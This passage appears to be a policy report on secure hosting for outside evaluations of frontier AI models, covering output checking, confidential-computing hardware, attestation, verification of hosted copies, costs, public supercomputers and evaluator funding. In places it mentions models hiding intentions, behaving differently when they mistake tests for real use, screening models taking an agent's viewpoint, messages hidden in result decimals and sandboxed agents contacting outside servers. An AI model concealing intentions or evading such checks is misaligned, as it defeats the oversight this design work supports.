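However, the ten-person rule has no obvious equivalent for a model's internals. It works because statistical offices protect individuals and can count them. A model's design does not consist of units that a checker can count, and an average over 10,000 transcripts can reveal the number of layers as easily as an average over ten. Output checkers also mostly guard against honest mistakes, not messages hidden in the decimal places of a result, because vetted researchers would risk their careers by leaking data on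 purpose.

A person also can't judge a model's outputs as easily as a table of patients. Nobody can tell by looking at a probe's 16,384 numbers whether they also encode something else. Text is readable, but one day's allowance of ten megabytes holds about 2.5 million tokens, or nearly 1.9 million words, and a checker reading 250 words a minute would need 125 hours to finish it. Checkers might use another language model to screen the text, but the OpenAI investigation showed that such a model can adopt the viewpoint of the agent it is reading about. The sensible response is to release very little free text and to prefer numbers in a format fixed beforehand.

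Health researchers already face part of this problem when they want to take trained machine-learning models out of data centres, because the models can contain patient data from their training. The British GRAIMATTER project (2022) proposed that staff attack a model before releasing it, to see whether they can recover anything about the people in its training data. A host could similarly give a probe or an adapter to a team that tries to reconstruct facts about the larger model. A failed attack does not prove that the file is safe, but it is better evidence than a quick look at the numbers in it.

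### Who reads the results first

Someone at the developer is the natural choice to check results for trade secrets, because they know what the secrets are. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many details about safety are legitimately confidential and that interpreting them takes expertise. An outsider could easily let through a harmless-looking number that reveals a new design, or block one that every competitor already knows.

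But the developer also has a stake in the findings. Evidence that a model hides its intentions could delay a release or scare off customers, and the developer could withhold that evidence by calling it confidential. A statistical office, by contrast, rarely minds whether a study of hospital visits finds a large or small effect. Schnabl and colleagues note that misaligned incentives can lead to audits that do not serve the public interest. A developer could also draw out its review until after the release, when the results can no longer affect it. Even if the developer is honest, reviewing detailed results can reveal to it the private test questions that Bucknall and colleagues want to protect.

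The double-blind procedure avoids much of this because both sides give their approval before either knows the result. A developer can still refuse a test it expects to fail, but it can't run the test and then withhold the result. The procedure works well for a benchmark or a probe with agreed error measures, but less well for exploratory research, where the evaluator can't say in advance what form a discovery will take.

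For such findings, the host could appoint a reviewer whom neither side employs and set a deadline after which the result would leave the cluster anyway. The reviewer might ask the developer about a particular number without revealing the conclusion. A regulator could also do this job, and Schnabl and colleagues already assume that auditors share their code and data only with regulators. That would suit the evaluator, but the developer would have to trust the regulator with any design secrets in the results. Tlaie and Farrell's conflict-of-interest rules for assessors would also make sense for whoever decides which results can leave.

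If the developer keeps the right to block results, the host should at least publish how many the developer blocked. Suppose an evaluator produces 20 results, 4 of them bad for the developer, and the developer blocks 3 of those 4. Readers then see 1 bad result in 17, or about 6 per cent. If they know that 3 results are missing, they can work out that the true share is between 5 and 20 per cent, and they can ask why the developer blocked them.

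## From one GPU to a frontier-size model and many evaluators

The Gemini pilot ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A frontier-size model may need dozens of such GPUs, spread over several machines. The host then has more links to encrypt and more hardware to check, and the hardware costs enough that evaluators will have to share it.

### The memory sum

The number of GPUs needed to hold a model's weights is

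*N* = ⌈*P* × *b* / *M*⌉

where *P* is the number of weights, *b* the bytes per weight and *M* the memory of one GPU. The brackets mean rounding up. The trillion-weight model that needed 25 H100s at two bytes per weight would fit on 13 at one. Storing weights in fewer bytes is called quantization, and it slightly changes the model's answers.

Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is a convenient stand-in for closed models of unknown size. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format. Hyperstack, a cloud company that ran the model on H100s, reports that the files take up 1.56 terabytes.

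By the formula, 20 H100s would hold the model, but Hyperstack used 32. It split each layer evenly among the GPUs, so the number of GPUs had to divide both the model's width of 7,168 and its 96 attention heads (the units that link tokens to one another). The largest such number is 32. The next largest is 16, but 16 GPUs have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little for the model. With 32, about one terabyte remains for activations and for the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text processed so far.

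Newer GPUs have more memory, but a machine with eight B200s, at 183 usable gigabytes each, falls about 100 gigabytes short of what Kimi K3 needs. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives 16 B200s as the minimum and reports that the model barely fits on one machine with eight B300s, which have more memory. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 would need 70 H100s. Training all its weights, at 16 bytes each, would take 560 H100s.

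### Links between GPUs

GPUs that share a layer each compute part of the result and must combine the parts before the next layer can start. Anyone who could tap the links between the GPUs would see the model's activations. Nvidia's hardware protects these links to different degrees.

| Hardware | Largest protected group | Links between the GPUs | Room for Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 GPUs in one machine | Not encrypted | No |
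| B200 | 8 GPUs in one machine | Encrypted | No, but close |
| B300 | 8 GPUs in one machine | Encrypted | Yes, barely |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs in one rack | Encrypted | Yes |

The H100's eight-GPU mode isolates the GPUs as a group but leaves the traffic among them readable, as Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* This is tolerable in a guarded data centre, but not where the host is untrusted. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists encrypted links for the B200 and B300, but the feature arrived later than the chips. Users in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, had to wait for a new driver before eight protected B200s would work together. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Rubin rack as a single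 security domain with 36 CPUs. The measurements below can't be relied on for that rack, because they all come from older chips.

When a model is too large for the protected group, its activations have to travel over a network. A GPU normally sends data straight to the network card, but confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead go from the GPU to its own CPU, then to the other machine's CPU, and then to that machine's GPU. Asad and Grunseid describe this route but did not measure its overhead. A newer standard, TDISP, would let an enclave include the GPU and the network card directly, but the hardware and drivers they used did not yet support it.

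The host can reduce the traffic by giving each machine a different set of layers. Activations then cross the network once per machine instead of at every layer. For a model of Kimi K3's width, one token's activations take about 14 kilobytes at two bytes each, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens produces 1.4 gigabytes per crossing. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second between a CPU and a GPU in confidential mode. At that speed, each crossing would take about 0.14 seconds. (Kimi K3 also draws on up to eight earlier blocks of layers, so it might have to send nine times as much.) A delay of a second or so on a very long prompt would matter little to an evaluator. But these are calculated estimates, and the simplest option for now is to use one machine large enough to avoid the network.

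### Every machine must pass

Hyperstack's 32 GPUs were in four machines. A protected version would produce 36 attestation reports, one for each machine's CPU enclave and one for each GPU. The machines would also have to verify one another before exchanging activations, because a single impostor machine would receive a quarter of the weights, along with activations from every question.

The developer can enforce this with a key broker, a service that keeps the decryption key for the weights. In Nvidia's reference design, the broker releases the key only after the enclave passes attestation. For a cluster, the broker would have to wait until every machine and GPU had passed, so one failed check would stop the run.

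Requiring all 36 checks to pass will cause false alarms. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of failing for an innocent reason, such as outdated firmware, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 per cent. Attestation usually happens only once, at startup, so a machine that replaces a broken one halfway through a run needs its own check before it gets the key. It would help for the host to keep a spare machine that has already passed.

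### What encryption costs with several GPUs

The measurements differ widely again, as they did for single GPUs.

| Measured by | Task | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Model with 229 billion weights, long answers | 1.5% of throughput on four B200s; about 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model on eight B200s, answers of 256 tokens | 14% of throughput |
| Nvidia | Model with 397 billion weights on B300s | 1 to 7.5% of throughput |
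| Verma and Drean | Several models, on one GPU and on eight | About 1% to over 100% more time per token |
| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on eight B300s | 21 to 30% of throughput |

All three teams have a commercial interest in reporting low figures, but Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, published the least favorable ones, which makes theirs more believable.

As with a single GPU, the low figures come from adapted software. The increase of over 100 per cent occurs with ordinary vLLM handling few requests at a time, which is a problem for evaluators who want to read activations with the British AISI's vLLM tool.

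The slowdown also depends on the kind of test. While a model reads a prompt, its GPUs have to exchange data about all the tokens at once, and a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more output. A multiple-choice test with long questions and one-word answers is therefore among the worst cases. For fine-tuning, Verma and Drean found that training a small adapter lost 30 per cent of its speed, while training all the weights lost only 21 per cent. The adapter gives the GPUs less work, so fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

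### Why the serving software is hard to move

The weights are useless without software that can run them quickly, and that software is specific to the model and the machines. Even for Kimi K3, an open model, this took a lot of work. Its layers use two kinds of memory, so the vLLM team had to redesign the cache. They also wrote special routines for the new layers and for traffic between GPUs. On release day, the software worked only as a prebuilt package because it depended on unreleased versions of other programs.

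Moving the model to older GPUs changes the calculation. On H100s, the four-bit weights need a different routine because the standard ones target newer chips. The developer of a closed model has to do the same work without help from outside programmers.

A developer might therefore bring a simplified version to the cluster. It could leave out speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. Leaving it out would slow the test without changing what the model can do. For Kimi K3 on 16 GPUs, speculative decoding raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Stronger quantization to save memory would be worse, because the evaluator would be testing a slightly different model.

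### Does the hosted copy behave like the product?

Copies of a model can differ even when nobody cheats. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions that when some companies served the earlier Kimi K2, its tool calls were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to those of a reference version. The paper also cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

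Comparing answers word for word doesn't work. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different results, and the order depends on what else the GPU is processing. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, running the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though the most likely token was selected at every step.

Their method allows for this noise. Many programs pick a token by adding a random number *g*ᵢ to each logit *z*ᵢ and taking the highest total:

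*s*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. A starting number called a seed determines all the random numbers. A checker with the same model and seed can therefore recalculate the totals and measure how far the token that the provider reported falls short of the highest one:

δ = max *s*ᵢ − *s*(reported token)

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9, and *T* is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest provider reports the second token and δ is 0. If a provider reports the first token instead, δ is 0.3. A small rounding error rarely changes which token has the higher total, and in the experiments over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the average from trusted machines.

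This detected four-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. A small temperature change, from 1.0 to 1.1, was harder to detect in one model when the two sides used different GPUs.

The hosted copy could serve as the reference for a closed model. The evaluator would collect answers from the public product and replay them inside the cluster, which takes little compute because a model processes existing text several times faster than it generates new text. The developer would have to disclose the seed or let the evaluator set the temperature to zero. The developer would also have to supply the system prompt and the full chain of thought, because every token depends on the text before it.

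Other checks need less cooperation. *Token Arena* (2026) compares two services' token probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts and converts the difference into a score out of 100. It classes a service as faithful at 99.5 or above, and as quantized or modified below 95. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers to everyday questions. It is hard for a provider to treat such prompts differently from ordinary traffic, but they would not reveal a product that differs from the tested copy only on dangerous topics.

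To find that kind of difference, the evaluator also needs to ask the public product about dangerous topics, and its developer can read those questions. The evaluator should therefore write a second set of questions on the same subjects for this purpose and keep the real test inside the cluster. Some of these questions should come from accounts that the developer can't link to the evaluator. Otherwise, the developer could route them to the tested version.

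### What one evaluation costs

Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, or $2 per GPU. This was a "spot" price, for machines that the cloud company can take back at short notice, so a host that needs them reliably would pay more. At that price, the 11-hour question set discussed earlier would cost about $700. Studies of small models cost far less. The 2.4 GPU-hours that Goyal and colleagues needed to run their transcripts through four open models would cost about $5 at the same rate.

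Agents are much more expensive. Epoch AI gives a figure of $300 or 72 hours per problem for FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics benchmark, so two or three problems cost as much as the whole question set. One agent using the whole cluster for 72 hours would cost $4,608. To bring that down to $300 per agent, the cluster would have to serve at least 16 agents at once.

A test of 100 such problems would cost $30,000, enough to rent the cluster around the clock for about 20 days. That just fits into the four weeks that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum, leaving little time to repeat anything. If the evaluator also read activations, and the fivefold slowdown that McCann-Sayles and Verma measured applied here, the same work would take 14 weeks. The estimate could be wrong by a large factor, because a commercial price includes the seller's profit and is a poor guide to how many GPUs were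 busy.

Analysing the results can cost more than producing them. METR's investigators used $400,000 of credits on the Hugging Face transcripts, enough to rent the 32 GPUs for more than eight months.

### Keeping evaluators apart

At these prices, a host will want several evaluators to share one loaded copy of the model. This can work for ordinary question sets, but the serving software has to keep each evaluator's prompts private from the others. To save time, vLLM can reuse its calculations when two prompts begin with the same text. One evaluator could then guess the opening of another's secret prompt, send it, and see whether the answer came back unusually fast, which would suggest the guess was right. The host should switch off this reuse between evaluators.

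Sharing can also affect the results. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only 16 of 896 groups of weights. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in models of this type, the choice of groups can depend on what else is in the batch. One evaluator's heavy load could therefore slightly change the answers another evaluator gets.

Each evaluator who fine-tunes or steers the model needs a separate copy. At Hyperstack's price, running one copy for four weeks costs about $43,000. Copies for four evaluators cost about $172,000 and occupy 128 GPUs.

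Public supercomputers have some experience with mixed demands. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre has set aside about a dozen of its more than 2,500 machines for AI services and gives each group of users an isolated software environment. The rest of the system runs finite jobs from a queue, which suits a question set but suits agents less well, because the model has to stay available for days while they work. CAIS's usual 48-hour limit, for example, would cut off a 72-hour run. The Swiss environments share a control system, though, and after the OpenAI incident a host with secret tests should be wary of anything shared, so separate enclaves would be safer.

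### Before a launch and after a test

Demand will peak just before a release. If five evaluators each need a private copy of the model for 20 business days and the host can run only one at a time, the last evaluator finishes after 100 business days, or about five months, which is longer than any developer will wait. The host can run several copies at once and free the machines for other work between launches, or evaluators can agree to divide the tests among themselves. Whoever sets the order should publish it in advance, because a developer that hosts the cluster could otherwise put its harshest critic last.

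The model may also change while evaluators are testing it. Storing ten checkpoints of Kimi K3's size takes 16 terabytes, and loading one through a single encrypted link at 3.5 gigabytes a second takes about seven and a half minutes. But running a $30,000 agent test on all ten would cost $300,000. An evaluator could instead run the full test on an early checkpoint and only the question set on later ones. If the model answers 2,000 questions once each and gets about half right, a change of roughly three percentage points between checkpoints would be more than chance would usually produce. A larger change would justify repeating the agent test, as would any new training aimed at the abilities being tested. The release candidate should get the full test even if its score hasn't changed, since a question set can miss a change in how the model behaves over several days.

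Data that the enclave writes to disk are the easiest to delete. Trask and colleagues describe software that encrypts these data with keys that exist only in the enclave's protected memory, so the data become unreadable when the enclave shuts down. The GPU's memory is not encrypted, so the host must make sure it is wiped before the next evaluator arrives.

The drawback is that a crash also destroys the keys. An evaluator on the third day of an agent run would lose the whole run, so long tests need saved copies encrypted under a key stored outside the enclave. Whoever holds that key can later restore the data, including a model fine-tuned to remove refusals. The developer and the evaluator could each hold half of the key, so that either could make the saved copies permanently unreadable by destroying their half.

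## Public compute: what state-funded machines can contribute

At the price Hyperstack paid, a private copy of a frontier-size model costs about $43,000 to run for four weeks. The largest evaluators can afford that, but few university groups can. Governments already fund computers big enough to run such models and give researchers time on them. These machines can clearly help with some kinds of evaluation. They are less suited to evaluations that involve closed weights, because engineers designed them for open science, with many users sharing a network, storage and administrators.

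### The main programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), still a plan when Anderljung and colleagues wrote about it in 2022, began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and counted 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners at the start. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a company blog post, describes the pilot as a federation of federal supercomputers, cloud credits from industry, datasets and trained models, so it has no single size. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), but NSF is now making it permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run the programme's operations with a partner centre in Texas (SDSC, 2026). That $7 million a year covers coordination, a web portal, user support and training, so it will not buy many chips.

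NAIRR serves researchers and educators based in the US, according to the Department of Energy (DOE). They apply through the NAIRR portal, and Granted reports that allocations follow a monthly cycle. Safety no longer comes first among the program's stated aims. In 2024, NSF wrote that the pilot would initially support research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", along with health care and the environment. NSF's current description emphasizes American leadership and scientific discovery. Safety researchers can presumably still apply.

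One strand, NAIRR Secure, is led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy and supports research on data that only approved people may see. OpenMined's *One Year In* mentions a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that used it to develop models for writing cancer reports within the limits of American health privacy law. In that project, the patient records were confidential and the researchers owned the model. Evaluating a closed model is different because the model's confidential details must be kept from the researchers themselves.

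Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which joins an ARM processor to a GPU of the H100 generation. The government pays for it through UKRI, the public research funder, which also invites researchers to apply for time. Of all these programmes, the British one has the clearest link to safety testing. The AI Security Institute's staff use Isambard-AI, and *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-hosting service that the Bristol centre designed largely for them.

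EuroHPC, a joint European Union body, finances supercomputers with the member states. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. EuroHPC awards computing time through calls for proposals. The EU is also setting up AI Factories around these machines, which are centres that offer companies computing time and help. Conciatore and colleagues say the aim is to open supercomputers to users beyond universities, including start-ups and small firms in fields such as health care and weather prediction. They do not list testing other companies' models as a use, though a small evaluation company might qualify as a start-up.

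CalCompute, California's planned public cloud, has no machine yet. SB 53, a state law of September 2025, created a consortium to design it, preferably as part of the University of California, and to report by January 2027. Under the law, CalCompute is meant to advance AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable, a purpose that could include evaluation. The work depends on funding from a later budget.

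Public machines are large enough to run frontier models, though they have other limits. Alps, the main computer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), has 10,752 GH200 chips in 2,688 four-chip nodes, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 across 32 GPUs, and the same number would take up eight of Alps's nodes, or 0.3 per cent of the total.

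### Testing open models, four months behind

The simplest use of a public machine is to test a model whose weights anyone can download. Watson and colleagues ran Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights, on two Isambard-AI machines with four GPUs each. They used Kubernetes, software that starts programs across many machines, connects them and restarts them when they fail. The service gives many users continuous access to the same version of the model. For a single user, the model began answering after 120 milliseconds and produced 22 tokens a second. At 20 requests a second, the service produced about three times as many tokens as a setup that followed the Bristol centre's existing instructions.

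These figures measure speed on prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Watson and colleagues don't report a safety test, so their paper shows that evaluators could work this way but provides no safety findings.

Tests of open models matter in their own right because nobody can recall the weights after someone finds a fault, but they are a weaker guide to closed models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so an evaluator who tests the best open model in November learns roughly what closed models could do in July. METR found that the length of task an AI agent can complete had doubled about every seven months over six years (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). At that pace, a model four months ahead could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long (2^(4/7)). METR has measured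 faster growth since 2024, which makes the gap wider.

The four-month lag is also an average, and a closed model could be much further ahead in one dangerous field. If the estimate compares published models, as such estimates usually do, the lag behind models that developers still use only internally is longer. Some faults also don't transfer between models. Whether Claude misbehaves when it mistakes a test for real use depends on how Anthropic trained it, so research on Llama can't settle that question.

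### Methods, and tools that stay outside

An open model that is a few months old is usually good enough for developing methods. Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data* (2024) reports that the first 35 projects to receive time from NAIRR included work on the safety and security of language models. Public machines also let researchers train models. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models trained on Alps, the largest of which has 70 billion weights. Researchers who control the training can save copies of a model during training and study when a behaviour first appears. Each copy of a model that size takes about 140 gigabytes, by Conciatore and colleagues' figures, so a thousand copies would fill 140 terabytes, and Alps has about 700 times that much temporary disk space (100 petabytes).

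The drawback is that a method can work on the models it was developed on and fail on others. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did much better on Gemma than on Mistral when given only the text. Someone still has to test a new probe on the closed model before relying on it.

Public machines could also run the evaluator's tools while the model stays with its developer and answers over the internet. METR's ordinary evaluations resemble the evaluator's side of this arrangement. Developers give METR access and free tokens, and it has published summaries of pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It is harder to find an example of a public supercomputer running only the evaluator's tools. In Bristol, the model and the sandbox ran on the same computer.

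One advantage of this arrangement is that the developer keeps the weights, so a thief who breaks in on the evaluator's side gets test questions or a key to the interface, but no model. In its *Updates*, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for public models and had later probed its servers, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Public machines could also take over the analysis. METR's investigators had to use OpenAI's own model to read OpenAI's transcripts, and an open model on a public computer would have given them a second analysis from a model with no tie to the company.

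A supercomputer is an awkward sandbox for agents. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) explains that CSCS allows jobs to reach the internet but forbids web crawling, monitors the volume of outgoing data, and wants to be able to stop suspicious jobs quickly. Those rules would catch a bulk download, but probably not an agent that sends a few kilobytes of commands to somebody else's server. After the Hugging Face break-in, a public laboratory should not want to be the source of such an attack.

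The deepest tests of this kind may not need public machines. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The researchers get the model, the machines and the staff's knowledge in one place, but not a computer outside Anthropic's control.

### What closed weights would demand of a scientific machine

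As far as published accounts show, no one has yet hosted closed frontier weights on a shared public computer. The nearest offer in the US comes from OpenMined, a NAIRR partner, which invites researchers to test AI systems on private datasets without exposing the data. This protects the evaluator's questions, but a developer would also need the weights protected from other users and from the people who run the machine.

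The first difficulty is the network. Supercomputers are fast partly because one machine can write directly into another's memory. This traffic bypasses the operating system and the firewall rules that keep cloud customers apart. The Bristol team, using a method from earlier research, gives each job a numerical label, and the network's switches deliver data only between programs with the same label. To test this isolation, the team gave an intruding program another job's label and service number. The program still could not connect, because the system also checks a property of each program's environment that the program can't change from inside.

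The labels add little delay. Small messages took 3.11 microseconds instead of 2.22, but Kubernetes caused the slowdown, not the labels. However, programs that use the fast network currently run with extra privileges on their machine, and Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a broad attack surface and undermines the isolation. They also describe their attempt to break in as preliminary. These weaknesses matter little for Llama, whose weights are already public. The developer of a closed model would want the extra privileges removed and a red team to spend several weeks attacking the system.

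The processors are a harder problem because no software update will fix them. The enclaves described earlier rely on features of Intel's and AMD's processors that the GH200's ARM processor lacks. An evaluator on Isambard-AI or Alps could therefore not get an Intel or AMD attestation report, and whoever administers the machine could in principle read its memory. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires much more than such a report. GPUs that hold weights must prove their identity and firmware to outsiders, and check one another before exchanging data, without relying on the host. A public centre would have to buy different machines to meet this standard.

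*C8s* (2026), a design for running Kubernetes inside enclaves, acknowledges that somebody still has to guard the room because of the physical attacks described earlier. The SL5 standard would require an escort for anyone in the building without formal authorisation. A scientific centre could enforce this more easily for one locked room than for a hall that maintenance crews and visiting engineers use every week.

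The developer would also have to adapt its serving software to a machine it doesn't otherwise use. Most serving software targets Intel and AMD processors. When CSCS tried to run GLM-5, an open model, it had to drop Nvidia's ready-made package because no ARM version existed. The Bristol team had to assemble its own software for Llama in two stages.

### The Swiss trusted environments

CSCS is developing a service that comes closer to what hosting closed weights requires. In April 2026, Conciatore and colleagues described Trusted Computing Environments, meant for hospitals and medical researchers whose patient records must not reach the computing centre. CSCS provides only the machines, storage and network. The institution that owns the data installs and runs everything else in the environment, including the logins and the software that serves models.

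Each environment is a separate cluster on its own virtual network, with rules that block connections to every other user. Only the institution holds the keys to the encrypted storage, so CSCS can't read the disks. All data entering or leaving is also encrypted. The compute machines have no disks of their own and start afresh after every reboot, which would be useful when the developer wants proof that nothing remains after an evaluation.

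A developer using such an environment for an evaluation would send in encrypted weights, start its serving software, and give the evaluator an account. CSCS would see that 32 GPUs were busy and how much data had crossed the boundary, but not the prompts, the answers or the stored weights.

The protection has a gap, however. Conciatore and colleagues require that CSCS have no access to data "at rest or in transit", which doesn't cover weights in use. These sit in readable form in the memory of a machine that belongs to CSCS. A diskless machine also has to load its operating system from somewhere, presumably from CSCS, and whoever supplies that system could alter it. The paper describes no attestation that would reveal the change. CSCS has agreed not to look and has given up the ordinary means of looking, which is very valuable when the operator is a public body with no reason to cheat. But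 the protection still rests on a promise, and a developer who fears a foreign intelligence service will ask what happens if one of CSCS's administrators breaks it.

Each environment also has only one tenant, while an evaluation has two parties with secrets. If the developer is the tenant, it can read the evaluator's questions, just as it can on its own servers. If the evaluator is the tenant, it holds the keys to the weights. The two parties could run the double-blind procedure inside the environment, but it depends on attestation, which the hardware lacks. A trusted third institution could be the tenant, but it would receive both parties' secrets.

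The service is not ready in any case. CSCS does not consider the environments fit for sensitive production work until an external assessment and certification are complete, and both were still pending in April. Speed is another obstacle. The environments use the same Kubernetes platform on which CSCS tested a small training job, which took 1,165 seconds at best, compared with 81 seconds under the centre's usual job scheduler. GLM-5, spread over two machines, had timeouts because its GPUs could not yet use the fast network directly. The Bristol results suggest that CSCS can fix this, since both sites use the same make of network.

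### Is public hosting worth it?

The best argument for a public host is that it has no model to sell, so it does not gain if a test goes well. It can also admit a doctoral student with a good idea on the same terms as METR. Developers currently choose who gets access, and they tend to choose organisations they know. A public host could make that choice instead, at least for the part of the work that needs compute.

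NAIRR is not fully independent of companies. Its partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, which contribute resources to it. A public host also depends on the government that pays for it. NAIRR's stated aims changed within three years, and an evaluator whose research no longer fits them may find the next application harder. A government could also favour tests that embarrass foreign developers, or discourage tests of a company it depends on for defence. If an American model were hosted in Britain or Switzerland, its developer would face export questions as well as worries about the weights.

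Slow allocation is a serious objection. If a programme decides on applications once a month, an evaluator who applies on a random day waits 15 days on average just for the decision, which is longer than the notice outsiders often get of a release. A host can reduce the delay by approving evaluators in advance and setting aside machines for them. The Bristol team reserved a group of machines so that ordinary jobs could not use them. The dozen or so that CSCS has set aside for AI services would be enough for Kimi K3. Conciatore and colleagues worry that reserved machines sit idle at quiet times, which supercomputing centres try hard to avoid, but this seems a minor drawback for 0.3 per cent of Alps.

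The age of the hardware is a harder problem to solve, because public centres replace their machines every few years while developers buy new ones constantly. H100-generation chips can still run a frontier-size model, but the links between the GPUs are not encrypted.

Storing closed weights on a public machine would also make it a target. The weights of three rival companies would be worth more to a foreign state than any of the science on the machine, and its operators would have to defend them on a university budget. The developers would be right to refuse to store their weights there. If a government wants to host closed weights, it should build a small separate facility with enclave-capable chips and its own staff. It should leave the big scientific machines to open models, new methods and the evaluators' own tools, since they can already support this work.

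### Who pays the evaluators

Free machines are of limited use to an organisation that can't pay its staff. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its contributions in 2024 totalled $13.6 million, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC, though the two figures are not quite comparable because donors often spread a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single source, more than METR's total contributions that year.

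METR has $71 million, enough to rent the 32-GPU cluster for four weeks about 1,650 times. But its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money, according to Business Standard. Public compute would therefore do little for METR and much more for a university group with a $50,000 grant.

METR is funded by donations, including money from Britain's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It acknowledges, however, that it accepts large numbers of free tokens from the companies it evaluates. Those companies can stop providing tokens at any time, so METR is less independent than it appears from its finances.

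Other evaluators sell to the companies they assess. LMArena, which runs the Chatbot Arena ranking, raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with, and says that paid evaluations were earning revenue at a rate of more than $30 million a year. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists model evaluations for xAI among its past projects. A company that pays for a private assessment wants accurate results, so selling one is not corrupt in itself. It becomes a problem when the evaluator also publishes a ranking in which its customers compete.

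Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, citing the urgency of the work, but said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and take no funding from it. That is hard to reconcile with Accenture's contract, unless the rule applies only to the deepest of Anthropic's three levels of access, which only METR has so far.

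*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the most developed proposal for pooled funding. Its model is the German TÜV, which began after a boiler explosion in 1865, when factory owners founded an association to inspect their boilers. Each AI company would pay a share of its investment in general-purpose AI, for example 0.05 per cent, into a common fund. A company that invests between $19 billion and $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

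This removes the worst incentive, because a developer could no longer drop an assessor whose report it disliked. A weaker one remains, because Koivula and Tlaie want the first money to come from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. If an assessor alarmed the whole industry, the companies might give less the following year. Having an independent non-profit run the fund, as they propose, would help, but only a compulsory levy would stop the companies from withdrawing their support.

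| Who pays | Example | Conflict removed | Conflict left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in cash | Anthropic and Accenture | None | A harsh report may cost the evaluator its client |
| The developer, in free tokens | METR's evaluations | No fee depends on the report | The developer can stop the tokens |
| Donors | METR | Salaries don't depend on developers | Donors have causes of their own and may leave |
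| A pooled fund | Koivula and Tlaie's proposal | Developers no longer choose or pay their own assessors | The industry as a whole still controls the supply of money |
| A government, in cash | The European AI Office's contract with METR | No company money | The government may steer what gets tested |
| A government, in compute credits | Anderljung and colleagues' proposal | Evaluators can pay for what they use | The developer still decides who may have an account |

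Anderljung and colleagues proposed public compute credits that evaluators could spend on models hosted elsewhere. These could replace METR's free tokens and make it a paying customer. NAIRR only partly does this, because some of its credits come from the companies themselves. Evaluators would no longer depend on the developer for free tokens if the government bought tokens at the ordinary price and gave them to evaluators. The developer could still close an evaluator's account or offer only the public product with its filters on.

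## Laws, codes and standards on evaluator access

Laws and codes could limit a developer's control over what outsiders can test. How a rule affects a secure evaluation cluster depends on whether it requires developers to admit outsiders, how deep their access must be, and whether it covers the machines they work on.

| Rule | Status | Must the developer admit outsiders? | How deep? | Which machines? |
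|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force; the Commission can use it since August 2026 | Yes, if the Commission asks | Interfaces, other technical means, source code | Left open |
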